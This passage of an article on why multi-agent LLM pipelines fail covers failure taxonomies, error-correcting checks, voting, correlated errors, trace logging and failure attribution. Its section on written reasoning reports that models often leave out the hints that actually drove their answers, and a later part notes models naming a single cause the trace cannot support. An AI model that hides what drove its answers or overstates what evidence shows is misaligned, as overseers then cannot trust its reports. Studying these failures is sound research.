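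The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider what the reviewer can look up. Cognition's reviewer starts with only the changes but can open the rest of the code as needed. Anthropic also favours separate checkers when they can test a result without knowing its history. The pump chain's reviewer gets the drawback of isolation without the benefit, because it starts with a clean context and cannot open the annual report.

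Anthropic's January guide advises developers to divide work by the information each part needs, and warns against giving successive phases of one job to different agents. The pump chain is divided by phase, even though its researcher, analyst and writer all need the footnote. A single agent should probably handle all three phases, using subagents for separate searches of the trade press.

### How often instructions and coordination fail

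*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the most widely used catalogue of failures in agent teams. MAST identifies 14 kinds of failure, based on a close reading of 150 traces. Annotators agreed well on how to apply them (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The full dataset has more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven frameworks, and a language model can label traces with results close to those of people.

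The agent teams studied failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. They ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, so those rates don't show how often a team would fail today. The same kinds of failure may persist even as the rates change. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each kind's share of the failures in an earlier set of just over 200 traces.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
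| Specification | 41.8% | Disobeying the task's instructions; losing the conversation history; repeating steps |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Not asking for clarification; ignoring another agent's input; restarting the conversation |
| Verification | 21.3% | Checking the result incorrectly |

Better instructions would not necessarily prevent all of the 42% of failures in the specification category, which also includes agents that disobey clear instructions and agents that lose text they once had. The three kinds of loss in the pump example fall into two categories. An agent losing its history is a specification failure, while ignoring another agent's message or failing to ask for missing information is misalignment.

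MAST is also based on teams whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents with private contexts and finds failures that MAST does not include, such as agents never discovering a useful ability that another agent has. Other failures become worse, including agents distorting the scope of a task they have taken on. The paper argues that loss of conversation history does not arise when each agent holds its own context. This is true of history the agents share, but an agent can still lose its own instructions when the software summarises them.

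Counting faults in failed runs does not show which ones caused the failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so repetition is probably a normal part of exploring a problem. Incorrect verification differed much more between the two groups, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of that gap follows from the definition, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and submits it anyway has verified it incorrectly.

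## How far checks can make up for unreliable steps

Agents checked their results incorrectly far more often in failed runs than in successful ones, so better checks are an obvious way to make a chain more reliable. Let p be the chance that a step is right the first time, and v the share of errors that a check catches and the chain then repairs. The chance that the step ends up right is

p + (1 − p) × v

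O'Reilly's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic Failure* applies this formula to a chain of ten agents, each right 98% of the time. The first two rows below are its results, and each of the other two changes one assumption.

| Check | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 82% |
| Catches and repairs 90% of errors | 99.8% | 98% |
| Same, but shares half the agents' blind spots (v = 0.45) | 98.9% | 90% |
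| Catches and repairs 90% of errors, but spoils 1% of correct outputs | 98.8% | 89% |

The last row matters because most outputs are correct before the check. A check that damages 1% of the correct outputs cancels more than half of its gain.

The value of v also depends on the kind of error. O'Reilly recommends software that rejects an output with missing fields or the wrong data type and makes the agent try again. Such a check might catch every badly formatted message, but it can't distinguish a profit of $44 million from one of $34 million, because both are valid amounts. The article also counts every failure the check catches as a recovery, although an agent may fail again when it retries.

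### Checkers with the same blind spots

Checking helps least when a model checks its own work. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, describe an experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange toy blocks. Only 40 of its 100 first plans were valid. When a program checked the plans against the rules, it caught every invalid one and sent back the mistakes, and GPT-4 eventually produced 88 valid plans. When GPT-4 checked its own plans instead, only 55 of the final plans were valid, and it had approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

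Models released after GPT-4 (2023) show the same tendency. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 21 models as checkers. For reasoning models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek, checking helped most when the answer came from a different model family, less when it came from another model in the same family, and hardly at all when a model checked its own answer.

Mistakes by stronger models are also harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. According to the paper, this is because weak models contradict themselves, while strong ones stay consistent with their early mistakes. Qwen3-32B is also from the same model family as the checker, so shared blind spots may explain part of this difference.

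A model from another company isn't always independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A team may therefore gain more by giving its checker different information, such as the annual report in the pump chain, than by switching the checker to a different model.

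### A million steps without an error

A chain can run several agents on the same step and choose the result by vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

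Their system, MAKER, uses a new agent for each move and gives it the rules, the previous move, the positions of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The agent returns its move and the new positions. It does not receive the rest of the history, so it cannot copy mistakes from it.

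MAKER keeps asking new agents until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. To find the chance of a wrong decision, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains b wrong votes, it contains b + k right ones, so its probability is

p^(b+k) × (1 − p)^b

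Now change every right vote to a wrong one and every wrong vote to a right one. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence, which has probability

p^b × (1 − p)^(b+k)

The original sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever b is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one mirror image, so the right answer is also (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely to win overall. That gives

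chance of a wrong decision = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

If p is 0.99, p / (1 − p) is 99, and each extra vote in the required lead cuts the chance of a wrong decision by a factor of about 99.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong decision | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
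| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four takes only about 4.1 votes per step, because the first four votes usually agree. A task 99 times as long would need a lead of five for the same reliability. But the number of votes needed rises steeply as p approaches one half. At p = 0.6, a 99% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error requires a lead of 46 and about 230 votes per step.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025 that does not reason before answering. About one in a thousand of its short answers was wrong, so a lead of three votes was enough. MAKER also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, often because the output had become confused and repetitive. The system completed the puzzle without an error. One run doesn't establish how often it would succeed,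 but the number of undecided steps fell with each round of voting about as fast as the formula predicts.

One step needed 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some agents read a list backwards, so they treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the agents made the same illegal move but wrote the new positions differently. MAKER compares the move and the positions together, so it counted these as different answers. If it had compared only the moves, both would have counted as votes for the same wrong answer.

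### Which tasks can be split like this

MAKER needs steps so small that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. Each step must also depend on only a short description of the current state, and the software must be able to tell when two answers match. If each agent made 1,000 moves at once, it would almost never get all of them right, so the votes would hardly ever agree.

Someone also has to know how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues gave the agents a strategy to test whether they could carry it out, and left the harder problem of finding one to future work. In a small trial, they had agents break down multiplication problems by themselves and vote on each stage. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved all of the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

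A task can split neatly into steps and still contain one that the model usually gets wrong. Voting makes an error on that step more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes lowers the chance of the right decision to 23%. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places. With voting at every step, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort never solved the puzzle with 15 pieces a side, which takes 255 moves. It solved the version with 16 pieces a side, which takes 288 moves, 96% of the time, because that version didn't contain the steps that the model kept getting wrong.

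Their remedy restores a little context. When the votes on a step disagree, the model works out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before, and the system votes on what those longer attempts do at the disputed step. A bad move often causes trouble soon afterwards, which may lead the model to change it. This method solved the 15-piece puzzle every time. It would miss a step that every agent gets wrong in the same way, because the longer attempts begin only when votes disagree. Different models had trouble with different steps, so using several models as voters might catch some of these shared errors.

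Voting on computer programs is harder because two correct programs rarely have the same text. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that a vote among five attempts added only 2.0 percentage points on short programming problems and 0.5 points on a test of function calls. The pump chain's analyst could vote on each calculation, since correct calculations all give the same number. The researcher's notes would be much harder to vote on because five researchers would each write different notes.

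### Votes that are not independent

Majority voting among agents is much less reliable if their errors are correlated. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper by the software company Lyzr, that five independent agents with a 5% error rate produce a wrong majority only about 0.1% of the time. They report that Lyzr's product, which uses up to 13 agents per step, makes 3.4 errors per million. But they also put the correlation between errors by models from different families at about 0.08, and at that level their formula for correlated errors allows an error rate of about 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. Guaranteeing 3.4 per million with 13 agents would require a correlation below about 0.00005.

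Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured much higher correlations. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent votes that n judges are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

These nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

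Kohli counted an answer as correct if it was the most popular choice among 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the questions. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings. But a test with less disputable answers gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

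Correlation between voters doesn't always limit accuracy. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a majority vote with enough voters still reaches the truth if each voter remains more likely than not to be right, even under the influence of a shared cause. Only when something the voters share can make most of them wrong is there an error rate that more votes can't reduce, and it equals the chance of that happening.

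Majority voting can become much less reliable when agents share a bad source. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, gives an example with nine agents that are each independently wrong 20% of the time. Their majority is wrong 1.96% of the time. If in one case out of ten the agents share faulty evidence that makes each of them wrong 80% of the time, the majority's error rate rises to 11.57%. Adding more agents would bring that rate down towards 10% but never below.

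Checking the close votes first is the right choice in Krishnamaneni's example, and a team that can check only some decisions would probably start there. But if the faulty evidence makes each agent wrong 90% of the time, 24% of unanimous decisions are wrong, and checking close votes does worse than checking decisions at random. The overall error rate is then 9.98% with checks on close votes, 9.41% with random checks and 6.73% if the checks go where they help most, starting with the unanimous decisions. These results assume that the checker doesn't rely on the faulty evidence. In the milder case, where each agent is wrong 80% of the time, a checker that is always misled by that evidence would raise the error rate slightly, from 11.57% to 11.80%, if it checked every decision, but would lower it to 10.39% if it checked only the closest votes.

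### Checks at every handoff

A team also has to decide where in the chain to check. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested this on a chain with the same four jobs as the pump chain. The agents answered 140 questions about real companies' financial filings. After the researcher agent finished, software planted 346 errors in its notes, two or three per question, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The later agents could not see the filings.

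Singh and Pawar use Boeing's cost of goods sold, the direct cost of what a company sells, to illustrate the problem. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's notes give $71.2 billion. From the wrong figure, the analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3%, and the writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions. The reviewer approves the report because its reasoning is sound and its numbers are consistent. If the analyst had the right figure for the previous year, costs actually fell by about 4%. A reader who doubted the writer's explanation would have to trace it back through the percentage to find the wrong figure.

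Singh and Pawar measured how errors become harder to see by having GPT-4o look for suspicious claims after each stage, without access to the filings. The agents in this test ran on GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's notes, 60.4% after the analyst, 53.2% after the writer and 50.9% after the reviewer. Four other models read only the researcher's notes and flagged between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the errors. They caught wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, since a cost of $71.2 billion looks plausible for a company as large as Boeing.

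The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and compared three arrangements. The checks were simple programs that compared numbers in the text with correct reference values, allowing differences of up to 2%.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
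| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than method, but their experiment doesn't isolate timing. The check at the end could flag an error but nothing could then correct it, so errors were bound to survive at close to the rate with no check. A fairer comparison would send the flagged report back to the writer with the right numbers. That might fix a wrong cost figure, but someone would still have to find every percentage and explanation based on it, which is a good reason to check early.

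The check on the researcher's notes caught 75.4% of the planted errors by itself, and adding the other two checks raised this to only 76.9%. Singh and Pawar multiply the three checks' miss rates and predict that 10.6% of errors would get past all of them, but 23.1% did. The checks use the same method, so they tend to miss the same errors. Two more checks that used a different method would probably have caught more.

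Checking at every handoff lowered the quality score by 0.51 compared with checking at the end. In 87 of 266 interventions, the check removed a wrong number but the next agent didn't replace it with the right one, leaving a gap in the report. The size of the drop in quality is uncertain. Reports checked at the end scored 0.28 higher than those with no check, even though the end check couldn't change them, so much of the 0.51 difference may be noise. The model that gave the scores also judged only whether a report was consistent, without access to the filings, so it could give full marks to the false story about Boeing's costs.

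A team doing new work has no list of correct answers, so it should not expect the same results. It could still use software to check each number in the researcher's notes against the source document. This would catch a miscopied profit figure but not the missing footnote.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking works best on mathematical proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker rejects a wrong step however convincing it sounds, including mistakes that the model that wrote the proof tends to miss.

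Checks let agents produce far longer chains of correct reasoning than they could otherwise. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the language's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). If each line had independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a proof that long would have been error-free about once in 24 million attempts.

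Exact checking also makes each agent's failure rate matter much less. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds. If 10,000 agents attempted a proof independently and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. A majority vote would reject that agent's proof, but Lean would accept it. The team therefore needs a high pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and can ignore pass^k, the chance that all of them do.

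Published proofs come only from runs that succeeded, so they don't show how often runs fail or what those failures cost. Lean can reject a bad proof, but the agents still have to find a good one. Lean also checks a proof only against the statement it is given, so readers have to read that statement to know which result was proved. For example, OpenAI's result allows an outside force to act on the fluid. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the case with no outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

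Some questions about a proof can't be stated formally. A committee of five outside experts reviewed another computer-checked proof by OpenAI, about the quantum theory behind the strong nuclear force. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof but said it didn't properly credit the earlier human work it rests on.

### Work that nobody can specify exactly

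A well-known conjecture has a short statement that mathematicians have long agreed on. Most software has no such statement, so someone has to write one before a program can check the code against it. If a model writes it, it can misunderstand the requirement the same way each time. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn descriptions of programming tasks into formal specifications. On one set of tasks, two incorrect specifications in the same formal language meant the same thing 25% of the time. Using two languages designed to make shared mistakes less likely lowered this to 22%, and on a harder set from 10% to 6%. Agreement between two specifications is therefore some evidence that the model understood the task, but both can still be wrong in the same way.

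The weak point in StrongDM's plan to ship code that no person has read is that its scenarios can't test a requirement nobody thought to include. When a language model judges the results, it may also apply the same criteria for user satisfaction as the coding agent.

Sometimes only the person who asked for the work knows what would count as correct. Samani and Atkeson give the example of KnowNo, a robot planner that has to follow ambiguous instructions. A language model scores the possible next actions, and the system keeps those above a threshold. Its developers set the threshold using examples with known answers, so that the system keeps the right action with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks the user if several do. The guarantee holds only if new instructions resemble the examples, but nobody has to define the right action in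 advance.

The pump team could do something similar. "Report on sales growth" could refer to the 10% rise that includes the January purchase or the 5% fall that excludes it, and both calculations would pass an arithmetic check. An agent that saw both numbers could ask which one the reader wants, but it would need the footnote to see both.

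## Whether anyone can find out why an agent failed

When a wrong report gets past every check, the team has to work backwards from it by examining the chain's design, reconstructing the run from its trace, or asking why the model made a particular choice. The design is the easiest to get, because the team wrote it, and it helps with diagnosis. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, had language models diagnose 220 failed runs from three agent systems. The models named the faulty step in 30% of runs when given a description of the task and the system's design, and in 23% without that description.

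### What a trace has to record

Chen and colleagues placed software between the agents and their models to copy every request and reply. For each step, the software recorded which agent acted, all the text that agent read, what it wrote, and the name, inputs and results of any tool it called. The inputs mattered most, and step accuracy fell from 30% to 19% when the researchers removed them.

With only a log of outputs, the pump team would see notes that lacked the footnote. They couldn't tell whether the researcher had failed to find the page with the footnote or had opened it and left the footnote out.

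Ordinary monitoring data can have the same gap. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) simulated 216 failures in which one component picks a reference to the wrong record and a later tool updates that record. Given the full trace, five models identified the faulty step in 34% (Qwen 3.7 Max) to 97% (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) of cases. Given only the general-purpose fields of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software, the models still detected almost every failure but identified its origin at most 0.5% of the time. Nearly all their answers pointed to the later update, where the damage became visible. The choice of fields was conservative, and developers can record more.

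Some models also name a cause when the trace can't support one. Zhu and Pu built pairs of runs with different faulty steps, then hid certain fields so that the two runs in each pair looked identical. When plenty of other detail remained, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single step as the cause every time. Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5% of cases, and never when prompted to rule out the alternatives first.

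A trace should store each output before anything alters it. Samani and Atkeson point out that the 88 valid final plans in the toy-block experiment measure GPT-4 and its checker together, while the 40 valid first plans measure GPT-4 alone. A log of only the final plans would not show how much the system depends on its checker. The trace should also store the model name that the server returns with each reply. Zhu and Pu had to drop GLM-5.2 from their study because its returned identity changed between requests.

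Rerunning a failed run takes still more information. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved a simulated environment partway through 24 runs and restored it, using a fixed script in place of a model. The restored run departed from the original in nine cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time. The saved copies left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. Comparing the restored copies with each other would not have exposed the problem, because they all agreed.

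### Naming the agent and naming the step

Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step caused a failed run. The best-known test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. People read the logs and labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. They chose these labels without rerunning the agents with the step corrected.

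According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), the first methods identified the exact step that caused the failure in 25.5% of runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other. By August 2026, five methods running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 30% to 36% across the whole benchmark. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a method that identified the step more accurately than the earlier methods it was compared with, but every method tested was much less accurate at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

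Part of that difference arises because a run has more steps than agents to choose from. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. If four agents took ten steps each, a random guess would pick the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 2.5% of the time.

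Longer runs are harder to diagnose. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When. The runs typically continued for 48 steps after the one that introduced the error. The paper's method, which retrieves suspicious steps and checks them against earlier instructions, identified the exact step in 24.1% of runs and the responsible role in 51.1%. Always blaming the role most often at fault in each type of task would have identified the right role in 40.3%, so the method improved on this by only 10.8 percentage points. These results use DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger model might do better.

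People often disagree about the step too. When two annotators labelled the same run for Zhang and colleagues, they chose the same role 66% of the time and the same step only 40% of the time. In 38% of pairs, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found higher agreement on customer service runs (a kappa of 0.91, with an average of 29 steps) than on coding runs (0.67, with an average of 120 steps).

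### High scores without a diagnosis

A method can score well on some benchmarks without analyzing what went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step as the decisive one was right 67% to 96% of the time on the sets they examined. That rule did little better than chance on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step. They recommend reporting how much a method outperforms the best rule that ignores the contents of the run.

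Failures that researchers create deliberately can contain other clues to which step was faulty. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then introducing one error. It keeps only errors that turn success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), so each labelled error has been tested for its effect on the outcome. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a simple word-counting classifier could identify the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*, even though it looked at each step's reasoning without comparing it to other steps. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, identified the faulty step in 58.8% of runs from one of these systems.

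In that system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. A team that bought such a judge because of its benchmark score would get poor results on its own runs.

A word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% on a second benchmark, which mixes planted errors with natural ones. The classifier found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. The pump team's failures will be natural, so the results on natural errors are more relevant to it.

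### When several errors interact

Benchmarks need a rule for choosing one cause among several, and their rules differ. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest serious error that nobody repaired, so an agent that faithfully carries out a bad instruction is not at fault. Chen and colleagues blame the point where the system missed its last assigned chance to recover. If a reviewer had the job of catching an error and missed it, they blame the reviewer's step.

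If the pump chain's reviewer had access to the annual report and still approved the draft, the researcher would be at fault under the first rule and the reviewer under the second. The team could reasonably fix either agent, or both.

Some failures have no decisive step. Of 596 failures that Naagarajan and Streif examined in a simulated shop and airline, 66 (11%) included an action that made success impossible. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person when it could still have finished the job.

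Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, divide responsibility for a failure among the agent's steps rather than assigning it to a single cause. They restart the agent many times from successive points in the failed run and measure how often it then succeeds. Each step's share is the drop in the chance of success at that step, divided by the chance of success at the start.

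| Point in the run | Chance of success | Share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | |
| After the agent searches the wrong folder | 40% | 20% |
| After it settles on a wrong diagnosis | 10% | 60% |
| After it edits the wrong file | 0% | 20% |

In this invented example, one step accounts for most of the loss, but in 30 of the 47 failed coding runs by Qwen3.6-27B that Shen and colleagues measured, no single step accounted for even half of it. The largest drop usually came early, before the agent had changed any code, and often followed an ordinary action such as reading a file. In one run, a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of a plotting program, and its successes fell from nine in 32 restarts to none.

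Four models from OpenAI, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also read the 47 runs and marked the first mistake in each. Only seven of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in the agent's measured chance of success. At 66% of the steps they marked, that chance did not fall. The two GPT-6 models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

The 66% probably overstates how often the models were wrong. Shen and colleagues used as few as 16 restarts on each side of a marked step. With 16, a real drop in the chance of success from 35% to 25% would go undetected about a third of the time. Their measure also can't detect a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the pump chain's researcher always leaves out the footnote, the chance of a correct report is zero from the start, so it never drops. Shen and colleagues exclude such tasks and keep only the 21 of 150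 on which the agent succeeded in two to six of eight attempts.

Restarting also takes a lot of computation, with about 331 restarts for each failed run. Simulations suggest that even this many would identify the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time.

### Correcting one step and rerunning

An attribution is easier to test if it comes with a correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested such attributions in four steps, using 62 failures from the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. They kept failures that an agent repeated on most attempts, which are similar to those Shen and colleagues leave out.

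1. A model reads the failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action.
2. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step and carries out the new action.
3. The original agent continues from there five times.
4. As a control, the software repeats the agent's original action at the same step and lets it continue five times.

The score is the success rate with the correction minus the success rate of the control. The control matters because an agent may succeed on a second try without help. When the researchers picked a step at random and changed nothing, agents still succeeded 28% of the time.

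Among 13 models, Grok 4.7's corrections raised the success rate the most, by 51 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5's raised it the least, by 32. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting in this comparison, but at the highest setting Haiku's corrections raised the success rate by 47 points. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

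In one run, an agent worked out a customer's compensation but sent an incomplete email about it. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with once in the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund at step 42, and the agent then never succeeded, compared with three times out of five in the control.

The pump team could run the same test by putting the footnote back into the researcher's notes, running the other three agents five times, and comparing the reports with five from the original notes. A large improvement would show that the correction works, but not that the fault began there, a limit Canale and Soulis acknowledge. For example, correcting the growth figure in the writer's draft would also fix the report, although the error came from the researcher.

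These results look much better for AI diagnosis than those of Shen and colleagues, but the two studies test different things. If an agent would always make a particular mistake, its chance of success doesn't drop when it makes it, yet a model that knows the right action can still repair the mistake. The back-office tasks also depend on overlooked facts that a careful reader can find in the record, whereas failure in the coding runs often began with a search that looked reasonable.

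A smaller test changes only what an agent can read. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the earlier steps fixed, edits the context at one decision, and compares the model's choices with and without the edit. This comparison can distinguish missing information from information that was present but buried in other text. If adding the footnote to the analyst's notes changed its answer from 10% growth to a 5% fall, the missing footnote would have caused the error, and the team could learn this without rerunning the writer or the reviewer.

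All these tests depend on an accurate restoration. Canale and Soulis checked that every earlier tool result matched the original exactly. Shen and colleagues made a similar check and had to reject about a quarter of their runs.

### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove an answer

Reruns can show that an agent chose badly because of something it read, but not how the model weighed what it read. The model's written reasoning appears to explain this. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that such reasoning was often incomplete in Anthropic's 2025 experiments with hinted answers, where models acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

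*Lie to Me* (2026) ran similar tests on several families of reasoning models and found much higher rates of faithful reasoning, but the rates depended on the scoring method. A Claude Sonnet model classified the reasoning as faithful 69.7% of the time, while a combination of keyword matching and another language model gave a rate of 82.6%. For hints that relied on the model's tendency to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The newer figures alone are therefore not enough to show that models' stated reasoning has become more faithful since 2025.

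Models were less likely to acknowledge hints that worked through social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. They also mentioned some hints in their reasoning but not in their final answers. This matters when an agent hands off only its final message. If the researcher writes "the request seems to want good news" in its reasoning but not in its notes, a trace without the reasoning would lose the best clue to why the footnote disappeared.

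Hint experiments are easier than a real diagnosis because the researchers know which influence to look for. During a long run, an agent reads hundreds of pages, any of which might have affected its choice. An engineer can test the agent's stated reason by changing the text it refers to and checking whether the agent chooses differently.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Naagarajan and Streif applied it to whole agent runs. They recorded a Llama 3.1 model's activations just before each action in 660 customer service runs, measured how far each step's activations were from the average for successful runs, and scored each run by its most unusual step.

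| Warning sign | AUROC for detecting failed runs |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Difference in wording from successful runs | 0.55 |
| Verdict of another model (Mistral 24B) | 0.43 |

Activations were the best warning sign of failure, but their AUROC fell to 0.68 after the researchers adjusted for transcript length. It was 0.62 on a separate set of failures where no tool had reported an error. The agent was also weak by current standards, succeeding in only 64 of 660 runs.

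This method detects that something is unusual but doesn't explain what. When the agent gave up, picking the step with the most unusual activations was no better at finding the labelled step than a rule based only on position. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so customers who use a model only through a provider's server can't use it.

Other work uses the internal activations of the model making the diagnosis, not those of the agent that failed. Xu and Gao tested a classifier on the activations of Qwen3-8B as it read a run. The classifier found the first faulty turn in 78% of runs with planted errors but only 31% of runs with natural ones. GPT-4.1 found it in 55% of runs with natural errors, using only the text. None of these methods recovers an agent's reason for a choice, such as why the researcher agent left out a footnote worth $60 million.

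### Whether a partial explanation is enough

An engineer may not need to know the exact step or the true reason for a failure. If a diagnosis narrows the search to a few steps, the engineer can read those and find the fault. The evidence that diagnoses can do this is fairly good. A simple method that *DeFA* (2026) tested on Who&When named the exact step 27% of the time and came within three steps 61% of the time. However, that seven-step range covers about a third of an average run in the benchmark, which limits how much reading it saves. On the much longer runs that Zhang and colleagues collected, their method came within five steps 37% of the time. That 11-step range covers only about 7% of an average run, so a correct answer saves a lot of reading.

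Written reasoning can help even if it is incomplete. When Xu and Gao deleted the agent's reasoning from 311 runs, the accuracy of the three judges, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, fell by 42 to 46 points, from a little under 60%. The errors in these runs were planted, and may be easier to see in the agent's reasoning than natural mistakes would be. Still, the judges found faults in the reasoning that they missed in the actions alone.

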